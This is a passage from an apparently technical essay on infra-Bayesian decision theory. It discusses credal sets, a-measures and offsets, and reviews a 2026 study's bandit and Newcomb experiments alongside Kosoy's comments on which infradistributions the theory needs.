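This score has the same form as a convex lower prevision because it is a minimum over a-measures of mass 1, with the penalty λ·p(x, y) as the constant term. It isn't normalised, since p is never 0. The constant term is useful here, but only in the learner's score, and the hypotheses are still credal sets. The penalty reflects a lack of evidence rather than a payoff on outcomes that an observation ruled out.

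Small changes to the setting, such as replacing the outcome ball with a simplex (the shape formed by all distributions on a finite set), make the problem NP-hard. A polynomial-time solution would then give polynomial-time solutions to many problems widely believed to have none. Affine credal sets alone therefore don't guarantee fast learning. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is hard.

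### An agent that stores constant terms

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The agent represents its beliefs as a finite list of a-measures (λμ, b), where b is the offset, and applies the infra-Bayesian update to each one. Before rescaling, this update is linear, so it creates no new extreme points and the list never has to grow. The agent can combine hypotheses by taking a mixture or an infimum.

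They test it in four experiments on problems without states. The first compares the agent, given a single a-measure, with a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits. The two agents get exactly the same results, as they should.

In the second experiment, one arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism resets both probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round, compared with 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for an agent that always chooses the first arm. The Bayesian agents in this comparison are certain of one corner of the permitted region. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. An agent that maximizes its worst-case expected payoff over an ordinary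 credal set, with no offset, would too.

The third experiment is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, transparent box behind. The opaque box holds 10 when filled, and the transparent box holds 1. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α fills it with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The expected reward is 10 times that probability plus 1 − p, so it rises with p exactly when 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. The agent finds the best policy on both sides of this threshold. It knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start and does no updating, so neither an offset nor a credal set has any effect.

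The fourth experiment is the only one in which the agent learns under worst-case uncertainty. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, the other does so with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over which arm is which but plans for the worst case on whether the world is risky. The baselines are Bayesian agents that either maximise expected reward (greedy) or use Thompson sampling, which acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior.

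| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Prior chance of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
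| 0.01 | infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 0.01 | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the heavy losses of Bayesians with a badly wrong prior, but does no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right one. Its caution also increases its regret when the world is safe. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe at each pull of the trapped arm. Each choice of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a median regret of 39.6 means that the agent chose it 99 times.

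No agent in these experiments plans for the worst case over a credal set without an offset, and Aryal and colleagues don't run their own agent with the offset removed. Such a comparison would probably be uninformative in the fourth experiment. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, the trapped arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, so every arm in a risky world is worth at most 0.3. Every arm in a safe world is worth at least 0.3. The worst case is therefore a risky world, whatever has happened so far. A maximiner that conditions an ordinary credal set would act like a greedy Bayesian certain that the world is risky. In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's results already match those of a greedy Bayesian who is 99% sure of this.

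An experiment that isolates the offset needs a choice after an observation and a payoff on the branch that didn't happen. The urn bet in which yellow pays 1 would work, because the offset preserves the plan to bet on black and conditioning the credal set reverses it. Aryal and colleagues say that work on decisions with several steps is under way, and acknowledge that their regret bounds still grow linearly with time, unlike those for robust bandits.

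### How much generality the theory needs

The consistent update is one reason to go beyond credal sets. Another comes from *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021), which presents a theory of how an agent can reason about a universe that contains it. The theory's hypotheses cover computations and physical states together. An operation called the bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe carries out.

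In March 2022, Abram, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, advertised for someone who could explain infra-Bayesianism more accessibly. One commenter said that guarantees in uncomputable worlds had required generalising imprecise probability far enough to get a good update rule. A reply, evidently by Kosoy, questioned this. Its writer describes the theory as their own joint work and claims the bandit bounds that later appeared in Kosoy's thesis. The same reply credits an equivalent update rule to Gilboa and Schmeidler.

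Kosoy wrote that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice than a good update rule, and that it isn't clear which infradistributions the theory needs. Physicalism seems to work better with cohomogenous infradistributions, whose minimal points have λ + b = 1, than with crisp ones. The first learning results instead suggested using affine sets. In infra-Bayesian logic, cohomogenous infradistributions make conjunction continuous, while affine ones might allow efficient algorithms. Kosoy thought some synthesis might be possible but didn't know of one.

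Kosoy's post on the thesis lists regret bounds for non-crisp infradistributions as an open question. In a footnote, Kosoy suggested that a homogenous variant might remove one parameter from the existing bounds. When a reader asked for an example of the distinction behind this suggestion, Kosoy withdrew that part of the footnote and proposed a different construction.

Proving such bounds first requires a definition of when a non-crisp hypothesis is true. In the existing theorems, a hypothesis is true if the distribution of outcomes always belongs to the credal set for the chosen action. The urn posterior for g = 1/2 contains no a-measure with mass 1 and constant term 0, so no distribution of red and black balls could make it true in that sense.
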